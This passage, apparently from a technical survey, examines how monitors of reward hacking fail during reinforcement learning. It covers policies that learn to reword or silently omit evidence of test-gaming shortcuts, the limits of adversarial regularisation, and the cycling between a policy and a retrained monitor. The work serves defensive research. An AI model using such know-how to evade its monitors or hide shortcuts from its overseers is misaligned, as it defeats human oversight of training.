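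The calculation doesn't explain how common shortcuts became in the other three settings. At λ = 0.5 the detector penalised shortcuts more heavily than the probe did, yet the policies trained against it took more of them, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. The averages are also imprecise, because each setting had only five or six runs. The interval for the 40.9% average, for example, runs from 1% to 80%.

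The monitors in that table remained accurate, with on-policy AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00 later in training, so λ still had a difference in score to multiply. In such cases the penalty is too small, and raising it is the right response. The word-frequency classifier, by contrast, had lost that difference by step 240. A developer who sees shortcuts persist therefore has to use behaviour labels to measure on-policy AUC before deciding whether to raise λ.

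### What a large penalty does to honest work

The deterrence condition applies to any two outputs, including honest work and an empty file. An honest program that passes its tests earns 1 − λψ_h, while an empty file earns −λψ_e. If the KL term is ignored, the empty file is the better choice when

λ(ψ_h − ψ_e) > 1

At λ = 10, it takes a difference of only 0.1 in score.

One version of the self-report probe seems to have penalized honest programs more than they gained by passing. Between steps 61 and 120 at λ = 10, it subtracted an average of 1.99 reward units from honest passing programs, about twice what they earned for passing. The detector subtracted an average of 0.05. Only 2.9% of the honest programs scored 0.5 or more on the probe, so counting false positives at that threshold would not have revealed the problem.

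Jiang and colleagues continued ten runs with each monitor to step 360:

| Step | Empty answers, probe | Honest passes, probe | Empty answers, detector | Honest passes, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 41% | 18.5% | 26% | 24.3% |
| 240 | 74% | 7.2% | 17% | 26.7% |
| 360 | 90% | 2.2% | 21% | 21.8% |

In six of the ten runs with the probe, every answer was empty. Without a penalty, no answers were empty at step 120. By step 360, neither group of runs produced any passing shortcuts on the evaluation problems, so the shortcut rate did not reflect this difference.

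The penalty on honest code probably explains much of this collapse, but not all of it. One run with the detector also ended with 98% empty answers, although the detector penalized honest code very little on average. When the KL penalty was much weaker (β = 0.0001), the probe again penalized honest programs by about 2 reward units, yet honest passes stayed at 23.6%, close to the detector's 26.0%. At λ = 2, the penalty on honest code had reached only 0.75 units by step 360, less than the reward for passing. Honest passes at that step were somewhat lower with the probe than with the detector (16.8% against 21.5%), but the difference could be due to chance.

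A large λ can also weaken the effect of the task reward, even if the monitor does not change. In the group of four answers from the first section, the monitor gives a score of 0.2 to the honest solution that passes and 0.1 to the honest attempt that fails. At λ = 2 their advantages are +0.5 and −0.3. At λ = 10 both are +1.5, so training encourages the failed attempt as much as the correct solution. The shortcut that the monitor missed gets +2.5, still the highest in the group.

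Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, also means that a larger penalty reduces the influence of the task reward. As λ goes from 2 to 10, the standard deviation of the rewards in that group grows from 0.64 to 3.2, so one point of task reward adds 0.31 to the normalised advantage instead of 1.56. Girgis and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards and costs are combined before normalisation, changing the weight of one cost also changes the influence of the reward and every other cost. They recommend normalising each component separately before combining them, which gave steadier training and better compliance in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a maths task.

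Separate normalisation makes λ easier to interpret, but it can't correct the scores. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with the self-report probe, normalising its scores within each group and penalising only those above the average. Honest passes still fell to 2.7% of attempts over steps 260 to 360, although only three runs went that far. The researchers also tried penalising only the part of a score above 0.5, which spares most honest code. This kept honest passes at 17.1% over the same steps, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary penalty. But it doesn't penalise shortcuts that score below 0.5, and 5.2% of passing solutions were shortcuts.

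Refitting the probe on the completed labels worked best. The first probe had learned from early, incomplete labels. The new one, used with the same λ of 10, did not show the decline. Over steps 260 to 360, 26.2% of attempts were honest passes, and 0.5% of passing solutions were shortcuts.

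## What adversarial regularisation of a monitor requires

Refitting a monitor on better labels can separate outputs that it used to score the same, which a larger penalty weight can't do. But refitting mostly corrects scores on texts similar to the labelled ones. Adversarial regularisation tries to make the monitor robust on other texts too, by adding a term to its training loss that penalises changes in score when an output is reworded but the behaviour stays the same. If this works, the policy gains little by rewording its shortcuts, even if the monitor stays frozen afterwards.

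### The objective

Let x be an output as the monitor reads it, b its behaviour label (1 for a shortcut, 0 otherwise) and ℓ an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy. N(x) is the permitted set, which contains the rewordings that should get the same score as x. Training looks for the monitor that minimises

average of [ ℓ(ψ(x), b) + α · max over x′ in N(x) of |ψ(x′) − ψ(x)| ]

The weight α sets the cost of a change in score relative to a classification error.

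In the three-output example, the monitor gave the plainly worded shortcut a score of 0.95 and the rare wording 0.02. The plain shortcut's cross-entropy loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. If N(x) contains the rare wording, the new term adds 0.93α to the loss. Training could remove this penalty by lowering the plain shortcut's score to 0.02, but that would raise its classification loss to 3.9. Raising the rare wording's score to 0.95 removes the penalty without that increase.

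The scores don't have to become identical. If the largest change is ε, every rewording in N(x) scores at least ψ(x) − ε, which may leave enough of a difference in score for the penalty weight λ to deter them. In the same example, a score of 0.10 was enough for a penalty weight of 10 to deter the rare wording.

### Methods that resemble it

Several other methods also aim to make a classifier less erratic, but they leave different gaps:

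| Method | What it adds to training | Rewordings it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight regularisation | a cost on large parameters | any, because it doesn't test rewordings |
| Random-noise smoothing | the average change in score under random perturbations | rare ones with a large effect |
| Adversarial training on labelled hard examples | the loss on difficult texts, given their labels | those unlike the examples |
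| Adversarial regularisation | the largest change in score over N(x) | those outside N(x) and those the search misses |

Weight regularisation does not guarantee that a detector's score will change only slightly when its input does. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a transformer with only 14 million parameters to detect reward hacking in records of agents working at a command line. Training included weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector reached an AUC of 0.947, about level with a large language model used as a judge, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. But when they built a short sequence of tokens to score as low as possible, replacing one token raised the score from 0.003 to 0.877. This is not a case of evasion, because the sequence was artificial.

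For the next version they propose a smoothness penalty. With α as its weight, the formula is

α · average over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

where δ is a small perturbation and f(x) is the network's output. They expect this to put a provable limit on how far any small perturbation can move the output. An average can't do that. If one rewording in 1,000 lowers the score by 0.9 and the rest leave it unchanged, the average squared change is about 0.0008, while the largest is 0.81. Training a policy against the monitor selects for exactly that one rewording.

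Adversarial training on labelled examples also looks for the worst case, but it compares the score of x′ with a label, whereas adversarial regularisation compares it with the score of x. If the monitor scores x wrongly, regularisation pulls the scores of the rewordings towards that wrong score, and only the classification loss can correct the error.

The smoothness term comes from *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019), which used it to stop language models from overfitting during fine-tuning on small data sets. In that paper, N(x) was a tiny ball around x in embedding space, where a list of numbers represents each token. *SMART* approximated the maximum with one gradient step. Together with a second technique that limits the size of each update, the smoothness term raised the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 63.5% to 71.2% on a small test of logical entailment.

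*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also perturbed embeddings, but minimised the worst-case loss on labelled examples. The paper explicitly set security aside to study generalisation, and its method raised BERT's average score on a suite of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Both papers are good evidence that smoothness can improve accuracy on ordinary text, but neither shows whether a classifier would withstand a policy that gains from its errors.

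### Which rewordings belong in the permitted set

The rewordings in N(x) must accompany the same behaviour as x. Closeness to x in embedding space is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

Suppose a program hard-codes the expected test results and has a comment naming the shortcut. Deleting the comment removes a whole line, perhaps the one that most affects a word-based classifier. But the program runs exactly as before and still contains the hard-coded values, which the detectors that survived training in the HACKTRACE experiments of Jiang and colleagues relied on. N(x) should include this deletion because it removes little of the evidence, even though it changes the text a lot.

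The embedding balls in *SMART* and *FreeLB* can't include that edit at any radius, because the perturbations change each token's embedding without removing tokens. Zhu and colleagues describe their perturbations as strictly stronger than text edits, since they can reach embeddings that no real word has. This may be true of replacing one word with a similar one, but not of deleting a line or restructuring a paragraph.

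They chose embeddings partly because it is hard to construct word replacements that reliably preserve the label without asking people. If N(x) includes texts with different behaviour, the regulariser teaches the monitor to ignore a difference it should detect. For example, changing one expression can turn a hard-coded program into one that computes its answer, and the monitor should not give both the same score.

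Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this failure on images of handwritten digits. One classifier was proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They altered images within that limit, aiming to turn one digit into another, and asked people to label the results. The guarantee held, but it covered images that no longer showed the same digit, and the classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

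Solving this problem with a better measure of distance would be hard. Ideally, the distance would always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label every new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

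Developers therefore need edits whose effect on behaviour they can check. They can run code before and after an edit. For a reasoning trace, they can change only the reasoning and keep the actions and answer fixed, so the behaviour label stays the same. Belenky and colleagues did this when they tested paraphrases, leaving every command and tool call unchanged. However, rewording may remove the evidence of the behaviour from the trace, and then no monitor that reads only the trace can score it correctly.

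### How far the search has to reach

Even a well-chosen N(x) contains too many texts to check, so a search has to approximate the maximum. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) that training may then optimise a substitute for the true worst case. A model can become hard for one search to attack without becoming robust, which they call obscurity to an adversary. They reduced the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero by using searches that don't rely on gradients.

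In their paraphrase test, Belenky and colleagues made only a very limited search for rewrites that escape their detector. A language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 records that the detector had correctly flagged, and 7 of them (23%) then escaped detection. With so few records, the 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 41%. They tried only one rewrite per record. If five independent rewrites each had a 23% chance of escaping, at least one would escape 74% of the time, and a policy in training gets many more than five attempts.

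*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) used a much larger search, with up to 256 candidates in each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions of one text. For reward models with 3 billion parameters, an attack on a rejected answer succeeded if the edited version outscored the preferred answer. Inserting a sentence into a preferred answer succeeded if it raised the score at all.

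| How the reward model was trained | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Similar scores for paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

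The combination included simple edits, token swaps, inserted sentences and perturbed embeddings, but no paraphrases. It helped a lot against some of the attacks used in training. Plausible word swaps, which were not used in training, still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, although successful attacks needed more edits on average. This is probably the most relevant result for a monitor, because a policy also tends to write plausible text. Tamber and colleagues show that the same models look more robust when attacks have smaller search budgets, and stress that no method made a model perfectly robust to any of the attacks.

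Their weak result for paraphrase training seems to contradict *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a reward model was trained on its usual loss plus α times the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for one paraphrase of it. It was then tested on 28 transformations of prompts and answers, including changes to code comments. On the hardest chat questions, the transformations lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points and the regularised model's by 8.7. A model trained with the paraphrases as ordinary data, without the squared-difference term, lost 12.9 points. Regularisation also helped with transformations other than paraphrasing.

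Differences between the tests explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues fixed their transformations in advance, while Tamber and colleagues used a search that chose each edit based on the scores of earlier ones. Wu and colleagues expected attacks aimed at a particular model to do more damage. Paraphrase training may therefore protect a monitor from changes in wording that arise by drift, but not much from changes that training selects because they lower the monitor's score.

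A stronger search takes more computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) train classifiers built from large language models by adding a weighted worst-case classification loss to the ordinary one. They perturb the model's hidden states because this takes less computation than searching over words, but an eight-step search still accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. Running the search on a smaller copy of the model cut the computation per training step by about 20%. Combining this with training only a tiny fraction of the parameters saved 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. They also found that defending only the last token left the classifier vulnerable to attacks that changed several tokens near the end of the input.

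A search over wording may not be enough for a monitor that reads the policy's internal states. In all of Wong and colleagues' probe runs, the policy first exploited errors that the probe already made on the starting model's states. The policy's own internal states shifted in ways that lowered the score only later. Running reworded texts through the starting model would not reproduce this shift, because it comes from an update to the policy's parameters.

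### When the search finds nothing more

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write answers that the target reward model rated above average and a second reward model rated very low. They added around 1,000 of these answers to the target's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, and stopped after two rounds, when the attacks no longer succeeded.

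This is adversarial training on labelled examples, without a smoothness term, but adversarial regularisation raises the same question about when to stop. The search was effective at first against three leading reward models. Human raters confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled attacks on them, preferring the ordinary answer where the reward model preferred the attacker's. The search's later failure is therefore evidence that the new reward model had lost weaknesses of the kind this attacker could find.

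This doesn't rule out remaining weaknesses. The attacker looks for disagreement between two reward models, so, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss answers that both rate too highly. It also started from one 8-billion-parameter model, and another policy might write texts that this one almost never samples. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, which the researchers think was because the attacks were not very diverse. If so, the search may have stopped finding new kinds of errors after producing many examples of a few.

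In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that most papers proposing defences against adversarial attacks are quickly shown to be incorrect, and attribute much of this to how hard defences are to test. A developer could reasonably ask a separate team to attack the monitor with different methods before concluding that it is robust.

Training a new policy against the improved scorer is the more direct test. Bukharin and colleagues found that policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In their synthetic tests, the best result reached during training was only slightly better. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. A similar improvement to a monitor would mainly delay the point at which the policy began to exploit the monitor's errors.

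Tamber and colleagues found that the effect on policies was also positive but small. With the combined training, policies tended to stay closer to their starting point, which suggests they exploited the reward less. A language-model judge compared their answers with those of policies trained with the ordinary reward model. It preferred the answers from the combined training by about 46% to 43% under a weak KL penalty, and by about 46% to 39% or 40% under a stronger one, with the rest ties. These differences are statistically significant. Both studies concern preference rewards, so they don't establish how long a regularised monitor of reasoning traces would last.

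### Outside labels and honest text

The smoothness term rewards agreement between scores even when they are wrong. The behaviour labels in the classification loss must therefore come from a source other than the monitor.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested consistency training that uses only a model's own scores on guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. One guard model gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos trained six such models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score, using a target calculated from the model's scores for all the paraphrases.

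When the target was the average score, the models changed their verdicts less often, but partly because they rated everything as safer. For some models, no paraphrases remained in the confidently unsafe range. Accuracy on a separate benchmark with human labels fell by about 1%. A target that followed the main cluster of scores instead of the outliers, and otherwise leaned slightly towards unsafe, raised accuracy by 2% to 3% on average. Without the human labels, the average could have looked like the better target, because it usually produced fewer changes of verdict.

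A second language model can't always provide adequate labels either. For one of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, human raters confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. The samples were not identical, but the gap is large. A monitor trained on labels from a judge that missed so many failures would learn to treat many of them as honest work, and regularisation would extend those errors to reworded versions of the same failures.

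Too large an α can also make training favour a useless monitor. Suppose half of the training texts are shortcuts that score 0.95, each with a rewording in N(x) that scores 0.02, while honest texts and all their rewordings score 0.02. The average loss is then 0.036 + 0.465α. A monitor that gives every text 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 at any α, because its score never changes. Once α exceeds about 1.4, this constant monitor has the lower loss. A monitor that is both accurate and stable would have a lower loss than either, but training may not find one.

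In practice the loss of accuracy is usually less extreme. The accuracy of Wu and colleagues' regularised reward model fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original versions of the hardest chat questions, and from 84.6% to 78.9% on safety questions. This loss may be acceptable in exchange for stability under transformations, but if a monitor lost accuracy by producing more false positives, it would penalise honest work.

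Averages can also hide false positives on unusual styles of writing. Two of the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained became less stable on answers the models confidently rated safe when the paraphrases used styles absent from training, such as legal language. For one model, the share of these answers with at least one changed verdict rose from 19% to 27%. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a more serious case from 2023, in which seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Much of the problem came from treating predictable prose as a sign of AI authorship.

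Developers therefore need honest texts in varied styles, both in the monitor's training data and in the set used to measure false positives. They can also follow Tamber and colleagues, who penalise a rewording only when it moves the score in the direction an attacker wants. For a monitor, this would mean penalising falls in the score of a shortcut and rises in the score of honest text. The monitor could then give a shortcut a higher score, without penalty, when a rewording makes the evidence clearer.

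### What no regulariser can add

All of this works only if the text still contains evidence of the shortcut. If it doesn't, no text classifier can achieve an AUC above 0.5.

To prove this, suppose that for a given prompt, shortcuts and honest outputs produce every possible monitored text with the same probability. Draw one shortcut and one honest output at random and score their texts. The two scores then have the same distribution, so the shortcut is as likely to score higher as the honest output is. Call that probability q and the probability of a tie t. These cases cover everything, so 2q + t = 1. A tie counts as half, which gives

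AUC = q + t/2 = 1/2

The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for any amount of training data and any α. It agrees with the information bound of Anwar and colleagues, under which a trace with no information about the behaviour doesn't help a monitor that already has the prompt. Across prompts, a monitor could still exceed 0.5 by learning on which problems the policy tends to take shortcuts. But GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so this wouldn't help to discourage shortcuts.

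The two groups of texts usually overlap only in part. Total variation (TV) measures how much their distributions differ. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between a text's probability among shortcuts and its probability among honest outputs. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no texts. Schnell shows that if shortcuts and honest outputs are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2.

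There is a similar limit on AUC. At any threshold, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. The area under the highest curve that satisfies this condition is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives this bound for detectors of AI-written text and constructs a case that reaches it exactly.

If a share s of shortcuts have traces indistinguishable from honest ones, even a monitor that recognises all the others can reach an AUC of at most 1 − s/2, because the indistinguishable shortcuts outrank honest outputs only half the time on average. In Google's small training run, silent shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts. If their traces had been indistinguishable from honest ones, the limit for any monitor reading only the trace would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.82.

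Adding silent versions of shortcuts to N(x) would not help. The same text would then appear in training both as a rewording of a shortcut and as honest work. A high score would penalise the honest work, and a low score would let the shortcut through. Regularisation can therefore make a monitor less sensitive to wording, but it can't recover evidence that the policy left out of its chain of thought.

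But a fall in one monitor's AUC doesn't prove that the evidence is gone. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning and kept the commands and their results, their detector's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621. A new detector trained without the reasoning reached 0.763. Large language models used as judges had reached 0.917 on a similar set of records with the reasoning blanked out. Much of the evidence was still in the actions, but the first detector had learned to rely on the reasoning.

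## Updating the monitor while the policy trains

Adversarial regularisation prepares a monitor for rewordings that its developers can search for in advance. Developers can also correct the monitor during the run, after seeing what the policy writes. Each correction changes what training rewards, so the policy changes again. The best monitor depends on the policy and vice versa, which is the kind of situation game theory studies.

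### A game with two wordings

Suppose a policy can word its shortcuts in two ways, A and B. Developers can tune the monitor to either wording but not fully to both, because a monitor that flagged everything resembling A or B would flag too much honest work. The table gives the share of shortcuts that the monitor misses, in invented numbers:

| | Monitor tuned to A | Monitor tuned to B |
|---|---|---|
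| Shortcuts worded as A | 10% | 90% |
| Shortcuts worded as B | 70% | 30% |

Training pushes the policy to raise the share of misses, and the developers want to lower it. A best response is the choice that does best against the other side's current choice. If the monitor is tuned to A, the policy's best response is to write B. The developers' best response is then to tune the monitor to B, which cuts the misses from 70% to 30%. The policy's best response to that is to go back to A, and the developers have to retune the monitor to A.

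None of the four cells is a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of definite choices that are best responses to each other, so the updates cycle. But there is an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If each output is equally likely to be checked by either version of the monitor, both wordings escape 50% of the time, and the policy gains nothing by switching wordings. If the policy uses A for a third of its shortcuts, the developers gain nothing by switching versions either.

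The best fixed monitor, tuned to A, misses 70% once the policy has adapted. Developers who freeze a monitor commit to one column of the table, and the policy can adapt toward the best response to it over the whole training run.

### Why no single classifier is best

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that a much more general game has the same problem. A classifier sorts inputs into two classes, and an adversary may shift each input by a small distance to cause errors. The adversary receives a small penalty, either for each input it moves or for how far it moves them. With this penalty, the game has no pure equilibrium. Without it, a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the adversary shifts every input as far as it can, even where this achieves nothing.

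The argument follows the same cycle as the table. Because the adversary is penalized for moving inputs, its best response is to move only those close enough to the classifier's boundary to change how they are classified. The strip they came from now contains mostly inputs of the other class, so the classifier's best response is to reverse its classification there. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Training a classifier against one attack therefore always leaves it open to a different one.

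They also proved that a random mixture of classifiers can beat any deterministic classifier in the worst case. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one that is the best response to the strongest attack on the first, so an attack that works on one tends to fail on the other. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a mixture of two classifiers was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained one. On unaltered photographs, the mixture was slightly less accurate, at 80% compared with 83%.

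Several assumptions in this game may fail for a language policy. The adversary makes only small changes, whereas a policy can delete a comment or rewrite its whole trace, which makes it a stronger opponent in this respect. But the adversary also knows the classifier exactly and can respond optimally at once. A policy is weaker here because it learns only from the rewards of the outputs it samples, and it may never find its best response.

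The game is also zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses, but training a policy is not, because honest work that passes its tests suits both sides. If honest work earns more reward than any shortcut the policy can produce, then honest work and an accurate monitor are best responses to each other. They form a pure equilibrium, so the two sides don't start cycling.

Choosing a monitor at random matters less when its score serves as a penalty than when a threshold turns the score into a flag. The theorem concerns yes-or-no verdicts, but a penalty uses a graded score, and training raises the policy's average reward. Picking one of two monitors at random for each output gives the same average penalty as using the mean of their scores, but with more noise. Developers can therefore get most of the benefit during training by averaging several different monitors.

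### One round of updating

A developer who updates the monitor during a run repeats five steps:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy, at least some of them at random. Labelling only flagged outputs would reveal the monitor's false positives but none of its misses. Take the earlier example of a rare wording that starts at one output in 1,000, with its ratio to honest work growing by 5% per training update. A random sample of 300 outputs has a 26% chance of containing it at the start and a chance of more than 95% after 50 updates.
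2. Obtain a behaviour label for each sampled output.
3. Refit the monitor on the new labels together with old ones.
4. Test the new monitor on labelled outputs that played no part in the refit. The test should include the false-positive rate and the average score of honest work, since a large λ magnifies even a small rise in that average. It should also include old shortcuts, to check that the monitor still recognises them.
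5. Resume training. Scoring one fixed set of outputs with both monitors shows how much of any jump in average reward comes from the refit.

The old labels in the third step guard against forgetting. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the problem for a classifier that supplies a training reward. A kind of failure that is missing from the latest batch no longer influences the classifier, even if the model can still produce it. The remedy is to keep a pool of past outputs and draw the classifier's negative examples from a mixture:

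(1 − ρ) · current outputs + ρ · past outputs

where ρ is between 0 and 1. In the two-wording game, ρ = 0 produces the circle, because each refit prepares the monitor only for the wording that the policy is about to abandon. Refitting on the whole history resembles fictitious play, a procedure in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. In finite two-player zero-sum games, those averages converge to an equilibrium.

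### Training two models together

The most direct comparison between a frozen and an updated classifier comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trained the student with rewards from a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the teacher's answers from the student's. When the discriminator was frozen, the student was exploiting its errors after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was updated alongside the student.

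This is encouraging, but developers get the labels in distillation automatically, because they know which model wrote each answer. When they train a policy, they don't know in advance which of its outputs contain shortcuts.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier to recognise good reasoning and used it to reward a policy. They took three measures to keep this stable:

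- A replay buffer holds the 50 most recent batches, and the classifier trains on a balanced sample from it.
- The classifier gets three updates for each update of the policy, so that it doesn't fall behind.
- The reward has an upper and a lower limit.

The limits, known as clipping, are meant to keep one overconfident verdict from dominating an update. The reward for a token is log(D / (1 − D)), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reasoning is good. That reward is 6.9 at D = 0.999 and has no maximum. In practice clipping made little difference. A small model reached 58% accuracy on grade-school maths both with limits of ±5 and with none. A monitor score between 0 and 1 is already limited, so the other two measures are more relevant here, but the ablations don't test either of them separately.

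The trained policies did better than ordinary imitation of the expert reasoning in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. With one verdict per trace, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 85.8% of the grade-school problems correctly, compared with 70.1% after imitation. With a verdict on every token, the same model reached only 38.4%, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens. In some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, so the classifier's score was not a reliable measure of progress even though the classifier was being updated.

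Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set up an explicit game. A process reward model judges each step of a solution, and a generator tries to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the reward model accepts. The payoffs are:

| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
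| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The two models take turns, with five gradient steps for one while the other stays fixed. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps from reference solutions, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator. To damp the circling, the updates also take account of the previous gradient:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))

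Here z_t is the parameters at step t, η is the step size and F is the gradient of the loss. Replacing this update with a plain one lowered the average accuracy of a model guided by the reward model from 85.2% to 79.2%. Removing a bonus for varied output lowered it from 85.2% to 80.9%.

There are finitely many texts of limited length, so this game has an equilibrium in random strategies, but Juneja and colleagues point out that training may not reach it. Their proof of fast convergence needs a further condition because their regularisation only gives each player a unique best response. In a game that isn't zero-sum, that alone doesn't stop the players from moving further and further apart.

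The paper reports that guidance from this reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier one. The gain is about 2.3 points if its maths benchmarks are weighted equally. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with this reward model also solved 86.8% of a set of maths problems, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer. However, the reward model kept missing cases where a solution applied a theorem without checking its conditions, probably because the generator rarely made that kind of error.

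### Dynalize

Baldo and colleagues leave the scorer alone and add penalties to it during training. Their method, Dynalize, starts from a reward model fitted to human preferences, which the policy tends to exploit. The reward is

r = r_RM − λ · (number of listed penalties that apply)

where r_RM is the reward model's score and λ stays at 0.5. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent outputs with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes a description of one, such as asking a patient several questions at once. The system adds at most one penalty per round, and only if the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every output against the list. If no output in a step triggers a penalty, the system drops it. In effect, the list is a monitor that developers update by changing its instructions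 instead of its parameters.

The policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 200 steps on counselling conversations or on short stories. External benchmarks measured quality, MindEval (scored from 1 to 6) for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100) for stories:

| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Average late in training | Step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
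| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

"Late in training" means steps 150 to 200. On both tasks, training on the reward model alone gave a higher reward-model score but lower quality than Dynalize. Stopping that training at its best checkpoint would have avoided the decline in quality, but Dynalize's final quality was still higher than that checkpoint's.

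GLM 5.2 had also played the patients and graded the conversations, so its grades could have been biased in favour of its own penalties. Two other language models regraded the same conversations and found late advantages of 0.46 and 0.64, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. The counselling comparison used only one run of each kind, and no human experts graded the results.

Dynalize found 20 bad habits in the counselling run. Some of the rarer ones, such as breaking up sentences with dashes, disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones, including opening with filler, stacking questions, and crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed, persisted at low rates until the end. This may be partly because λ was fixed, so a habit still increased the overall reward if it raised the reward model's score by more than 0.5. Even so, replies showed fewer than two of the 20 habits on average,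 compared with more than four after training on the reward model alone.

Dynalize can only react to habits that already appear in the outputs. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until a penalty covered it. The sampling explains some of the delay. Each round uses two answers to each of 16 prompts. If a habit appears independently in 1% of answers, the chance that it turns up under two or more prompts in a round is about 4%, compared with about 84% if it appears in 10% of answers.

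Repeated patterns also spread into the reasoning traces, which the reward model never scored. In the writing run without penalties, the share of traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. As in the experiments that penalised only the summary, training on the answer changed the trace. A trace monitor may therefore need updating even when no one penalises the traces.

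Baldo and colleagues then tested whether they could use their discoveries to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies, in which the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the other triggered one, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after). The replies of a new policy trained on it again got better and then worse, while the reward-model score kept rising. Dynalize found mostly different habits with the new reward model, although stacked questions came back. Adding the evolving penalties again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

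This experiment retrained the reward model once and then kept it fixed for another run, so it doesn't show that repeated retraining would fail. The choice of training pairs may also have limited how much retraining helped. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so if that model wrongly rewarded something that no penalty covered, the new training data could also treat it as a sign of quality.

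### Where fresh labels come from

Hidden tests are the easiest source of labels for code, and they don't depend on how a model reads the text. But they measure whether a program is correct, not whether it contains a shortcut. Programs without shortcuts can fail them because of bugs, and programs with shortcuts can pass. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, 150 attempts passed the hidden tests but contained shortcuts, nearly always special cases for the visible inputs added to a program that worked without them.

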